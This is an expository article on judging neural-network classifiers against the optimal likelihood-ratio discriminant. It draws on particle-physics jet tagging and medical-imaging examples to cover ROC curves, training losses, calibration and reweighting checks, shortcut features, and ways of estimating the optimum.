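# Judging a black-box classifier against the optimal discriminant: what the comparison shows about interpretability

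## Classifiers, the likelihood ratio and two meanings of "interpretable"

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as images of diseased and healthy tissue, or the few particle collisions worth studying and the many that are not. Statisticians worked out the theory of this task in the first half of the twentieth century, for simple measurements. Today the classifier is often a neural network, a function with very many parameters that training adjusts to fit labelled examples. Its inputs may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Such a network is usually a black box, which Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, define as something whose inner mechanisms the observer does not know.

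The older theory still applies to the network. For any two classes, there is a score that no classifier can beat, and anyone who can compute that score can compare the network with it. How much the comparison reveals about whether the network is interpretable depends on what "interpretable" means, and people use the word in at least two ways.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers give each input a number, the classifier score, and use a threshold on that score to decide the class. Inputs above the threshold are classified as positive (diseased, or "signal" in physics) and inputs below it as negative (healthy, or "background"). The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that do. For example, if 500 of 1,000 diseased images and 48 of 1,000 healthy ones score above the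 threshold, the true positive rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 4.8%.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The name comes from radar. Larkoski (2024) recounts in *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* that engineers in the Second World War used such plots to rate "receivers", then often people, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane. An uninformative score gives a diagonal line, while a good score gives a curve that rises steeply at the left and then levels off.

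The area under the ROC curve, the AUC, summarizes the plot in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. (Larkoski integrates the other way round in his lectures, so there 0 is perfect.) One weakness of the AUC is that it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Physicists who look for a rare signal in a large background need very low false positive rates, so they often quote the background rejection instead, which is one divided by the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate such as 50%. For the images above it is 1/0.048, or about 21, meaning that about one healthy image in 21 is wrongly classified as positive.

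### The best possible score

Write p(x | positive) for the probability density of an input x among the positives, and p(x | negative) for its density among the negatives. The likelihood ratio is

r(x) = p(x | positive) / p(x | negative).

An input with r = 3 is three times as probable among the positives as among the negatives. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that, of all the rules that keep the false positive rate within a given limit, the one that accepts inputs with r(x) above some threshold t has the highest true positive rate. This result is now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

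The reason resembles sensible shopping. There is a budget of false positives to spend, and every small region of the input space offers some true positives at a price in false positives. The likelihood ratio is the return per unit of price, so the best plan is to buy the regions with the highest ratio until the budget runs out. Larkoski makes this exact with a Lagrange multiplier, and so does *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a work on the reinterpretation of particle physics results, where the whole problem comes down to one integral. Let A be any region of accepted inputs and consider

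TPR(A) − t · FPR(A) = ∫_A [p(x | positive) − t · p(x | negative)] dx,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The integral is largest when A takes in every x that makes the bracket positive and leaves out every x that makes it negative. The bracket is positive exactly where r(x) > t. Call that region A*. For any other region A it follows that

TPR(A*) − TPR(A) ≥ t · [FPR(A*) − FPR(A)].

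If A has no more false positives than A*, the right-hand side is zero or greater, and A cannot have more true positives either.

The argument depends only on which inputs lie above the threshold, not on the numerical value of r. If h is a strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm, then r(x) > t exactly when h(r(x)) > h(t), so the score h(r) accepts the same regions in the same order and traces the same ROC curve. The term optimal discriminant covers the likelihood ratio and all strictly increasing functions of it. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* adds the corollary that no other score has an ROC curve above the optimal one at any point, which rules out the disputes about which classifier is better that can arise when the curves of two ordinary classifiers cross.

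When the two classes are equally common, the probability that x is a positive is r/(1 + r), which increases with r. This function minimizes the usual loss function for training a classifier, as a proof in *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) shows.

The optimal ROC curve also has a characteristic shape. Larkoski shows that the likelihood ratio is its own likelihood ratio, so a value of 3 is three times as common among the positives as among the negatives. The slope of the optimal curve at threshold t is therefore t, and the curve can only flatten as the threshold falls. *On Ranking-based Tests of Independence* (2024) gives the general result that the optimal curve is always concave. So if a network's ROC curve dips inward by more than sampling noise would explain, the network is not optimal, and one can see this without knowing the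 optimum.

A score is optimal only for a particular pair of distributions and a particular input. At another hospital, with other patients and machines, the best score may be a different function. Cropping the images may lower the best achievable performance. Larkoski points out that rewriting the input without losing information leaves this limit unchanged, which allows a physicist to replace a long list of particle momenta with quantities that mean something to a person.

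Even the optimal classifier makes mistakes. Where the classes overlap, some positives look more like negatives, and no rule can get them right without getting more of the others wrong. The lowest overall error rate that any classifier can reach is called the Bayes error, and the rule r(x) > 1 attains it when the classes are equally common. Budhraja, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks*, illustrate the overlap with a toy problem involving two kinds of jet (a jet is a narrow spray of particles from a collision), those that began with a quark and those that began with a gluon. The number of particles follows a Poisson distribution with mean 20 for quark jets and 30 for gluon jets, and a second property, Gaussian with unit width, differs by 0.9 on average, so the exact likelihood ratio is easy to write down. Among jets whose particle count favored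 the wrong class by odds of at least two to one, the optimal classifier, using both properties, correctly classified only 11% of the gluon jets and 14% of the quark jets. These figures depend on the parameters of the toy problem, but in general an error by a network is not enough to show that the network is at fault.

### Two questions in one word

Someone who asks whether a classifier is interpretable may want to know whether a person can understand the function it computes, or whether it relies on the intended features, the input properties its designers meant it to use. Wetzel and colleagues observe that "interpretable" has many meanings, and their reasons for caring about interpretability include both concerns. Scientists hope to learn new concepts from a model, and they also want to make sure that its decisions rest on meaningful patterns and not on artefacts in the data. The physicist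 Jesse Thaler makes a similar distinction in his slides *Interpretable Machine Learning for Particle Physics* (2024). He proposes two practical goals: finding simple structure in high-dimensional data, which helps understanding, and assessing where systematic errors might come from, which is largely a question about features.

Take understanding first. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish an account of the mechanism, the operations inside the network, from an account of the function as a whole, from input to output. It is the function that the likelihood ratio bears on. Larkoski takes this approach to its limit: he keeps the lid on the black box, imagines a machine of unlimited power, and works out from physics which function it would have to arrive at. A person who can write that function down, and make sense of it, understands what such a machine computes while knowing nothing about its weights.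 (Physicists also have stricter definitions, such as the one in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), which ties the word to the form of the model.)

As an example about features, Thaler retells a story that he calls probably apocryphal. A classifier seemed to tell cats from dogs, but in the training photographs all the cats lay on living room couches and all the dogs ran about in fields. The couch is a shortcut, a property that predicts the class in the training data but that the designers did not mean the classifier to use. Thaler thinks people often start asking for interpretability when they have specified their task imperfectly. Here the designers wanted a cat detector but specified any function that separates one set of photographs from the other. The likelihood ratio depends only on how the photographs in each set are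 distributed, so it takes account of the couches, which are common in one set and absent from the other. A classifier that ignored the couches would, if anything, do worse on those photographs.

The two questions can easily have opposite answers. A child can follow the rule "call it a cat if there is a couch", but it relies on the couch rather than on anything about the cat. A network may respond only to ears and whiskers, as its designers intended, through a function too intricate for anyone to describe. When someone calls a classifier "interpretable", we therefore need to know which of the two questions they have checked.

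Particle physicists are in an unusually good position to ask both questions. An energetic quark or gluon from a collision branches repeatedly into a jet of particles, and the detector records only those particles. Jet tagging is the task of inferring what started the jet. In the theory of the strong force, gluons carry a larger charge than quarks, so gluon jets tend to be broader and contain more particles. From such reasoning physicists have built observables, quantities with a human definition that anyone can compute from the raw input, and they can try to describe a network in terms of them. Budhraja and colleagues, for example, split a network's output into a part that the number of particles accounts for and a remainder. Simulation supplies millions of labelled jets. Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, go further and generate synthetic jets from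 models whose probability densities they can evaluate, so they can compute the likelihood ratio for these jets and measure the gap between a network and the optimum. The worry about features is also concrete in this field. One discussion prompt in Thaler's slides is how to ensure that a classifier separates signal from background by significant features of the data, and not by the particular way a simulation produces soft (low-energy) particles.

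### The three-measurement example

A made-up medical case, small enough to solve completely, shows how the two questions can have different answers. Diseased and healthy images are equally common, and three measurements describe each image. The first is the brightness of a spot, which the disease makes brighter. The second is the exposure of the whole image. The third is the strength of a mark that the scanner leaves in a corner, which is stronger in the diseased images because the hospital sent most of its sick patients to one machine.

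Within each class, every measurement follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. Mean spot brightness differs by 1 between the classes. Exposure has the same distribution in both classes, but its correlation with spot brightness is 0.8, since a longer exposure brightens the spot along with everything else. The mean of the mark differs by 5/3 between the classes, and the mark is independent of the other two measurements.

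For two Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix Σ and whose means differ by the vector Δ, a single number d fixes the optimal performance:

d² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ, AUC = Φ(d/√2).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and d² is the squared difference in means, weighted by the inverse covariance. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is in this case a weighted sum of the measurements plus a constant, so it is Gaussian in each class, with variance d² and with means that lie d² apart. If this logarithm is used as the score, the difference between the scores of a randomly drawn diseased image and a randomly drawn healthy one is Gaussian with mean d² and variance 2d². The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d²/(√2 d)) = Φ(d/√2).

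Spot brightness alone has d = 1 and an AUC of 0.760. Exposure alone has d = 0 and does not separate the classes, but the two together do much better than spot brightness alone. Subtracting 0.8 times the exposure from the spot brightness leaves the class means 1 apart, because exposure does not differ between the classes, but reduces the variance from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The standard deviation is then 0.6, so d rises to 1/0.6 = 5/3. Exposure is a suppressor, a variable that has the same distribution in both classes but improves classification by cancelling noise in another variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same arrangement in a two-feature model, where one input is signal plus disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone. It contrasts suppressors with confounders such as watermarks in images. The scanner mark is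 a confounder of this kind.

The mark by itself also has d = 5/3. It is independent of the other two measurements, so the values of d² add, and all three together have d² = 50/9, or d ≈ 2.36.

| Measurements used | d | AUC | Background rejection at 50% true positive rate | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0 | 0.500 | 2 | 50% |
| Spot | 1 | 0.760 | 6 | 31% |
| Spot and exposure | 1.67 | 0.881 | 21 | 20% |
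| Mark | 1.67 | 0.881 | 21 | 20% |
| All three | 2.36 | 0.952 | 109 | 12% |

A radiologist would want the classifier that uses spot and exposure, because it measures the lesion and corrects for the lighting. The classifier that uses the mark detects only which machine took the picture and uses no information about the patient. Both have an AUC of 0.881, and their ROC curves are identical because the curve depends only on d, so no measure of performance on these images can tell them apart. Each function is a line of arithmetic, so the problem isn't that they are hard to understand. The highest AUC, 0.952, requires using the mark as a shortcut. The last two columns also show that the AUC can understate a difference, since background rejection rises fivefold when the AUC rises only from 0.881 to 0.952.

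With a real network in place of these formulas, the work goes best in a fixed order. The first step is to train the network. The second is to obtain an optimal benchmark, which is the performance of the optimal discriminant on the same task, either exactly or as a checked estimate. The third is to compare the two on the same inputs. If they are close, the optimal discriminant is a reasonable guide to the function the network computes, and interpretation can start from there. If they are not, the network itself needs interpreting, and the size of the gap limits how much one can learn about it from the optimum. The last step is a separate experiment to test the features, for example by altering the scanner mark while leaving the spot and the exposure alone and seeing whether the scores change.

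## How training brings a network close to the likelihood ratio

A network learns from labelled examples, without being given the two probability densities. A loss function assigns a penalty to each combination of score and label, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average penalty. A short proof shows that the usual loss is lowest when the score is r/(1 + r), but no real training run meets all of the proof's assumptions.

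### The minimum at a single input

Write p₁(x) for p(x | positive) and p₀(x) for p(x | negative), and let the score f(x) lie between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy, the most common loss for classifiers, charges −log f(x) for a positive and −log(1 − f(x)) for a negative, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. When the classes are balanced, the expected loss is

L[f] = −½ ∫ [p₁(x) log f(x) + p₀(x) log(1 − f(x))] dx.

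Suppose for now that f can be any function at all. Its value at one input then puts no constraint on its value at another. This allows the step that Moustakides and Basioti (2019), in *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation*, use for a whole range of losses: minimize separately at each fixed x. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

p₁/f − p₀/(1 − f) = 0, and therefore f = p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

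The second derivative of the loss, p₁/f² + p₀/(1 − f)² up to a constant factor, is positive, so there is no other minimum. Dividing f by 1 − f cancels the common denominator:

f/(1 − f) = p₁/p₀ = r.

The best score is thus r/(1 + r), the probability that x is a positive, and anyone who has this score can recover the ratio r. Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman (2023), in *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers*, call this the "likelihood ratio trick".

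In the medical example, we can look at spot brightness alone, which has a mean of 0 in healthy images and 1 in diseased ones. At a brightness of 1.6, the density is 0.333 for diseased images and 0.111 for healthy ones, so r is 3. Of 400 images with this brightness, about 300 are diseased. The table shows the average loss on these images for three possible scores.

| Score at brightness 1.6 | Average cross-entropy | Average squared error |
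|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.188 |
| 0.90 | 0.655 | 0.210 |

The best of the three is 0.75, and 0.75/0.25 gives the ratio of 3. The squared error in the last column is also lowest at 0.75. Squared error is (1 − f)² for a positive and f² for a negative, so the derivative of its average is zero when p₁(1 − f) = p₀f, which again gives f = p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, write the squared-error result in a form that is useful later. Let q(x) be the true probability that x is a positive. For two classes and one output, the expected squared error is

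E[(f(x) − q(x))²] + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))].

Only the first term depends on the network, while the second comes from the overlap between the classes. At brightness 1.6 the second term is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.188, the lowest value in the table.

Real training sets are rarely balanced. If a share π of the examples are positives, the two densities enter the loss with weights π and 1 − π, and the same derivation gives

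f/(1 − f) = π/(1 − π) · r.

With nine healthy images for every diseased one, the odds at brightness 1.6 fall from 3 to 1/3 and the score from 0.75 to 0.25. The imbalance divides the odds by nine for every input, so the order of the scores and the ROC curve do not change. As Nachman (2019) notes in *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches*, this factor is the ratio of the two sample sizes, and a user can divide it out. When the disease is rarer in use than in training, Richard and Lippmann recommend a similar correction, dividing the outputs by the old class shares and multiplying by the new ones. The network does not need retraining as long as the distribution within each class has stayed the same.

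### Losses with other outputs

Cross-entropy and squared error belong to a larger family. Rizvi and colleagues write the loss as −∫ [p₁A(f) + p₀B(f)] dx, where A and B are functions that the designer chooses. Its stationary point satisfies

r = −B′(f)/A′(f).

For the maximum-likelihood classifier loss, A is log f and B is 1 − f. The condition becomes p₁/f − p₀ = 0, so the output is the likelihood ratio. At brightness 1.6 the ideal network would return 3 instead of 0.75, so its output must be able to range from zero to infinity. Moustakides and Basioti work in the opposite direction, first choosing a strictly increasing function of r and then deriving losses whose unique minimum is that function. One of their losses, which is e^f for a negative and −f for a positive, yields log r, or 1.10 for this image.

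All of these outputs are optimal discriminants, so in theory the choice among them is a matter of convenience, but it can matter when data are finite. Rizvi and colleagues trained networks to separate two Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and means of +0.1 and −0.1, whose true likelihood ratio is known. They used a million samples, a quarter of them for validation, and trained 100 networks for each loss. The mean absolute error of the ratio was about 0.008 for both cross-entropy and squared error, but 0.015 for the maximum-likelihood loss. The largest deviations occurred where there were few data.

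Most of that difference came from the last layer. The maximum-likelihood networks ended in a rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Using an exponential instead reduced their error to 0.008 as well. So two networks with the same ideal output can differ in how closely they approach it, for reasons outside the derivation.

### The proofs of 1990 and 1991

Duda and Hart proved the connection for squared error and a simple perceptron, a network without hidden layers, in their 1973 textbook. Around 1990, several groups extended the proof to multilayer perceptrons, which have hidden layers between input and output. Ruck, Rogers and colleagues (1990) gave one such proof in *The multilayer perceptron as an approximation to a Bayes optimal discriminant function*, which Richard and Lippmann count among the derivations for squared error.

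Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990), in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, asked which losses have the property at all. They considered penalties g that depend only on the distance between the score and its target of 0 or 1. The ideal output is the class probability if

g′(f)/g′(1 − f) = f/(1 − f).

Squared error and cross-entropy satisfy this condition, but other powers of the distance do not. With cubed error, for instance, the odds f/(1 − f) equal √r rather than r, so the score at brightness 1.6 is 0.63 instead of the correct probability, 0.75. The network still ranks all images in the best possible order, because √r increases with r. Hampshire and Pearlmutter also analysed objectives that only identify the most probable class. A network trained this way can reach the lowest error rate without ranking the inputs within each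 side of r = 1, so the rest of its ROC curve may be poor.

Richard and Lippmann gave shorter proofs for squared error and cross-entropy, then tested the result. They trained three kinds of network on single-input problems with known densities, using 4,000 examples per class. The outputs followed the true probabilities closely where examples were common and poorly where they were rare. The loss explains this pattern. Hampshire and Pearlmutter had shown that minimizing squared error minimizes the squared distance from the true probability, weighted by the density of the inputs. *Least-Squares Learning and Approximation of Posterior Probabilities on Classification Problems*, by Shoemaker, Carlin and colleagues, likewise describes the expected outputs as weighted least-squares approximations. A large error on a rare kind of input therefore adds almost nothing to the average. This is inconvenient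 for a physicist who works at very low false positive rates, because the training set may hardly cover the inputs that matter most to her.

### What the proof assumes

Hampshire and Pearlmutter state three conditions: the class densities must not be infinitely complicated, the network must have enough capacity to model them, and the number of independent training examples must grow without limit. The derivation also assumes that training finds the minimum.

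The derivation assumes unlimited data, because its integral averages over the whole population, whereas training averages over a sample. If no two training inputs are identical, the loss on the sample is lowest when the network outputs 1 for every training positive and 0 for every training negative, and these outputs contain no information about the ratio. A large network can come close to producing them. Practitioners therefore watch the loss on separate validation data and stop training when it begins to rise. In Richard and Lippmann's simulations, accuracy fell when they cut the training set to 3,000 and then to 1,000 examples per class. Hampshire and Pearlmutter add that a smaller network is often better when data are scarce, since it can only learn the coarse features of an unreliable sample.

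A network can reach the minimum only if some setting of its parameters produces that function, or something close to it. Hornik (1991) proved in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* that a single hidden layer can approximate essentially any target function if it has enough units, but the theorem does not give a usable number for a particular task. In one of Richard and Lippmann's problems, each class had a density with two humps, and the humps of the two classes alternated along the axis, so the best decision changed several times. Networks with 24 hidden units followed these changes well, and the fit was worse with 12 units and with 4.

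Training may not reach the global minimum, since Hornik's theorem guarantees only that good parameters exist. Richard and Lippmann found their estimates fairly sensitive to the training algorithm's step size. The problem persists at modern scale. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling studies in high-energy physics, shows that the best learning rate and batch size shift as the amount of training grows, so settings tuned on a short run can limit the performance of a long one. It also notes that gradient descent on a structurally biased family of models may miss the optimum even with unlimited data.

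The training data must also have the same class densities as the data of interest, because a network approximates the ratio of the densities in its training set. Richard and Lippmann warn against the common practice of selecting examples that the network often confuses, because this changes the densities within each class, and dividing by the class shares cannot undo that change.

### How performance grows with data

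Since no training run meets these conditions, it helps to know how fast performance improves as a run gets closer to them. Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, measured this on JetClass, a public set of simulated jets with 100 million for training. Their transformer networks sort jets into ten classes, and the loss is cross-entropy. Training many combinations of network size N and number of jets D, with each jet used once, they found that the loss follows

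L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^0.44 + B/D^0.22,

where the floor L∞ is 0.32, with a 68% interval from 0.29 to 0.34. (Random guessing among ten classes would give a loss of 2.30.) The other two terms correspond to two of the conditions above, capacity and data.

The exponent for data is small, so halving the data term takes about 23 times as many jets. With B = 7.22, the term is still about 0.13 at 100 million jets, in addition to a floor of 0.32. A network of any size trained on the entire dataset would therefore remain well short of the limit that the fit implies. Vigl and colleagues also translated the loss into background rejection, in most cases at a true positive rate of 50%, and predicted further gains beyond 100 million jets.

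Simulating jets takes a lot of computation, so physicists usually train a network on the same jets many times. This lowers the loss the network can reach with a fixed dataset but hardly changes the scaling exponent. Reaching a given loss takes roughly ten times as much computation as it would with fresh jets, and the network eventually overfits.

The floor is an uncertain guide to the loss of the optimal discriminant, partly because it depends on the input. It was 0.74 when the networks received only the direction and transverse momentum of up to 40 particles per jet, and 0.33 when they also received particle types and track measurements for the same number of particles. The theory predicts this dependence, since each choice of input has its own likelihood ratio. A floor therefore provides no evidence about information that the input leaves out.

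Second, a fitted floor can be wrong. *How to scale your HEP ML models* tested the method on an artificial task with a known floor. Networks learned to predict the output of a fixed random network plus noise with variance 0.01, so none could have an expected squared error below 0.01. The formula that Vigl and colleagues used, fitted to all runs at once, gave a floor of 0.011, about 10% too high. A fit to the best runs near the floor gave 0.0101. Before the networks got that close, the loss followed a straight power law that gave no indication of the floor. A tagger trained on data from a set of about 11 billion jets simulated for the ATLAS experiment was still in this regime, and its floor could not be estimated reliably.

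If the loss on new data still falls when the training set grows, the earlier network was not optimal. If the loss has levelled off, this architecture with this input and training procedure has reached its limit, but the optimal loss may be lower. Measuring the gap requires a separate benchmark, such as the synthetic jets of Koller and Reyes-González.

### Checks on a trained network

Some failures can be detected without a benchmark. The easiest check is to compare the network's average score over the training data with the share of positives. The two should be equal, because the ideal score is the probability that an example is positive, and Richard and Lippmann recommend measuring any difference.

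A calibration curve applies the same idea at each level of the score. Held-out inputs are grouped by score, and the curve plots the actual share of positives in each group against the group's average score. Of the images that score around 0.75, about three quarters should be diseased. If the curve leaves the diagonal, the network does not give correct probabilities, though it may still rank inputs perfectly, as the network with cubed error does. A simple fix, which Nachman describes, is to treat the output as a one-dimensional summary, make a histogram of it for each class, and take the ratio of the histograms as the likelihood ratio.

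A classifier whose calibration curve lies on the diagonal can still fall well short of the optimal discriminant. In the balanced case, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class share, 0.5, is perfectly calibrated because half of the images it scores are diseased, but its AUC is 0.5. In the medical example, a classifier that outputs the exact probability of disease given spot brightness alone is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.760, compared with 0.952 for the best use of all three measurements.

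Calibration requires the score to be right on average among inputs with the same score, whereas optimality requires it to be right for each input. For a calibrated score, the avoidable part of the squared error has a simple form:

E[(f − q)²] = Var(q) − Var(f).

The shortfall is the variance of the true probabilities, Var(q), minus the variance of the scores. A constant classifier's scores have zero variance, so it has the largest shortfall of any calibrated classifier. Var(q) is unknown in practice, so the calibration curve cannot show the shortfall.

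Reweighting is a stricter check. Since p₀(x) · r(x) = p₁(x), weighting each negative by its likelihood ratio should give the negatives the same distribution as the positives. To test a classifier, one weights the negatives by its learned ratio f/(1 − f), corrected for class shares, and compares the distributions of as many observables as possible. The constant classifier fails because all its weights are 1, which leaves the distribution of healthy images unchanged.

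The classifier that uses only spot brightness fails the check on both measurements it does not use. Its weights make the brightness of the healthy images match that of the diseased ones. The scanner mark is independent of brightness, so its mean remains 5/3 too low after reweighting. Exposure, the suppressor, matched before reweighting but no longer does. Favoring bright spots also favors long exposures, and with a correlation of 0.8, the mean exposure of the reweighted images rises by 0.8.

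Comparing histograms can miss a difference that appears only in combinations of observables. Training a second classifier to tell the reweighted negatives from the positives can reveal such differences, although this classifier may share the limitations of the first. Reweighting also becomes noisy when the classes are far apart, because a few negatives with very large ratios then carry most of the weight. For two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the effective number of negatives is the actual number divided by e^(d²). With all three measurements, d² is 50/9, so the effective number for 100,000 healthy images is only about 390.

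Finally, one can retrain the network several times from different random starting weights. The spread of the scores at a given input shows how much the result depends on chance, and it tends to be widest where data are scarce. The spread does not reveal errors that all the networks share. When Rizvi and colleagues averaged their 100 networks with the maximum-likelihood loss and the rectifier, the average still departed from the true ratio in the sparsely covered regions. Agreement between retrained networks is also no evidence that they use all the information in the input. Testing that requires a different experiment, such as adding observables and seeing whether performance improves.

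## Choosing an optimal benchmark and measuring the distance to it

Checks such as calibration and reweighting can expose a poor network, but measuring how far it falls short requires knowing the optimum. The ways of finding that optimum trade exactness against realism. A researcher who invents the two densities knows the likelihood ratio exactly, but only for an artificial task. Simulated medical images are more realistic, and their likelihood ratio can sometimes be computed. Nobody knows the densities of real photographs, but researchers can use people's uncertainty about the labels to estimate the lowest possible error. Physicists also replace the real data source with a generative surrogate, a model whose densities can be computed, as Koller and Reyes-González did for jets.

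### Tasks with known densities

In *Optimizing Shallow Networks for Binary Classification*, Basioti and Moustakides (2019) used a task whose input is a single number. The first class follows a standard Gaussian. The second is a mixture, with 60% of its values from a Gaussian centered at 1 and 40% from a Gaussian centered at −3. When the classes are equally common, the optimal rule assigns every input between about −1.78 and 1.01 to the first class. They trained networks with 100 hidden units on 5,000 examples per class and tested them on 100,000 per class.

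| Classifier | Error, first class | Error, second class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule | 19.4% | 34.5% | 26.9% |
| Network with one of their new objectives | 17.8% | 36.1% | 26.9% |
| Network with the hinge loss, a common alternative | 14.3% | 40.1% | 27.2% |

The hinge-loss network has an average error only 0.3 percentage points above the optimum, but it misclassifies 5.6 percentage points more of the second class than the optimal discriminant does. The two densities are equal at the optimal boundary, so a small shift of the boundary barely changes the average error, because it removes about as many mistakes in one class as it adds in the other. A near-optimal error rate is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the optimal boundary.

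When the densities are known, the researcher can easily compute the exact answer, generate unlimited test data, and make the task harder in controlled ways. But a training procedure that works on single-number inputs with 10,000 examples can still fail on images with thousands of pixels, so a synthetic task is most informative when its dimension, sample size and class overlap are close to those of the real task.

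### Ideal and Hotelling observers

Researchers in medical imaging call the optimal discriminant the ideal observer. Its task is to decide whether an image contains a signal, such as a tumor, or only background and noise. Researchers use it mainly to rate scanners. If one design gives the ideal observer a higher AUC than another, its images contain more information about the signal, regardless of who reads them. The likelihood ratio rarely has a usable formula because it involves an average over every background that could lie behind the signal.

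The usual substitute is the Hotelling observer, the best score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. Its weights are

w = [½(K₀ + K₁)]⁻¹ Δ,

where K₀ and K₁ are the covariance matrices of the images without and with the signal, and Δ is the difference between their means. The squared signal-to-noise ratio of this score is Δᵀw. If the two covariance matrices are equal, that is the d² of the three-measurement example, and if the classes are also Gaussian, the Hotelling observer is the ideal observer. In other cases it gives a lower bound on ideal performance.

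Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2019), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks*, trained a convolutional network to approximate the ideal observer and a single-layer linear network to approximate the Hotelling observer. They simulated four tasks, each with a faint blurred spot as the signal. The last column of the table gives the efficiency of the convolutional network, which is the square of its detectability index divided by that of the ideal observer. (The detectability index is usually the d for which Φ(d/√2) equals the AUC.)

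| Task | AUC, convolutional network | AUC, linear network | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed spot, empty background | 0.890 | 0.831 | 99.1% |
| Fixed spot, random lumpy background | 0.907 | 0.808 | 94.6% |
| Spot of random place and shape, lumpy background | 0.853 | 0.508 | 95.1% |
| Fixed spot, clustered lumps as in a mammogram | 0.887 | 0.845 | no reference |

In the first task, the likelihood ratio is exact. The noise is Laplacian, which produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum over pixels, and the spot's brightness at each pixel limits how much that pixel can contribute. The linear score has no such limit, so a few extreme pixels can dominate it. In the third task, the linear score performs close to chance because its weights are fixed and the spot can appear anywhere.

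For the second and third tasks, Zhou and colleagues also had to estimate the ideal observer. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which averages over a long chain of randomly sampled backgrounds, with 200,000 per chain in the second task and 400,000 in the third. Nobody had applied this method to the clustered lumps of the fourth task. The evidence there is that the network beat the linear score and that adding a third convolutional layer did not noticeably lower the validation loss. This support is weaker, because a loss can level off above the optimum.

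The efficiencies also come from test sets of only 200 images per class. An efficiency of 94.6% and an AUC of 0.907 imply an AUC of about 0.913 for the reference, a gap of 0.006. With so few images, the standard error of an AUC near 0.9 is about 0.015, more than twice the gap. Scoring the same images with both observers makes the estimated difference more precise than either AUC alone, but detecting a shortfall of 0.006 calls for a much larger test set, which takes little compute to simulate.

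Zhou and colleagues called detecting and locating a signal together an important next step, and *Approximating the Ideal Observer for joint signal detection and localization tasks* (2020) applies supervised learning to that problem. The approach depends throughout on a believable simulation, and the optimum it yields is for simulated patients.

### Estimating the Bayes error from soft labels

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error of real data without densities and without training a classifier. They need soft labels, which give the probability that an input is positive instead of a plain yes or no. If q(x) is that probability, the best rule picks the more probable class and is wrong with the smaller of the two probabilities, so

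Bayes error = E[min(q(x), 1 − q(x))].

The estimate is the average of this minimum over the labelled inputs. For four images with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, the minima are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.175. The calculation does not use the images, so it suits hospitals that cannot share them. The estimate's accuracy does not depend on the number of pixels. With 10,000 correct soft labels, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 95% probability, according to a bound that Ishida and colleagues prove.

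Getting correct soft labels is the hard part. One annotator might hedge and place every probability halfway between its correct value and 0.5, while another might be overconfident and square the correct odds.

| Soft labels | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Estimated Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 17.5% |
| Hedged | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 33.8% |
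| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 9.5% |

A network with an error of 20% is 2.5 points from the optimum, but it would seem better than optimal compared with the hedged labels and far from optimal compared with the overconfident ones.

Random error biases the estimate even when it averages to zero. Suppose three annotators vote on each image, each voting "positive" with the correct probability q. The minority share is one third if they disagree and zero if they agree, and its expected value is q(1 − q). For the four images this gives 0.09, 0.16, 0.24 and 0, so the expected estimate is 12.3% instead of 17.5%. The estimate is too low because chance agreement is treated as certainty, and with a single annotator per image it is always zero. Ishida and colleagues remove this bias when the more probable class of each image is known. They average the share of votes against that class,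 so the random errors cancel.

The bias is small when there are many votes. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, considered 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into two classes, with about 50 votes per photograph. Earlier theory allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is too large to be useful for an error rate. They lowered this bound to 0.00276, or 0.276%. That is still more than five times the 0.05% error that a strong network reached on this task, so the method may be too coarse for very easy tasks.

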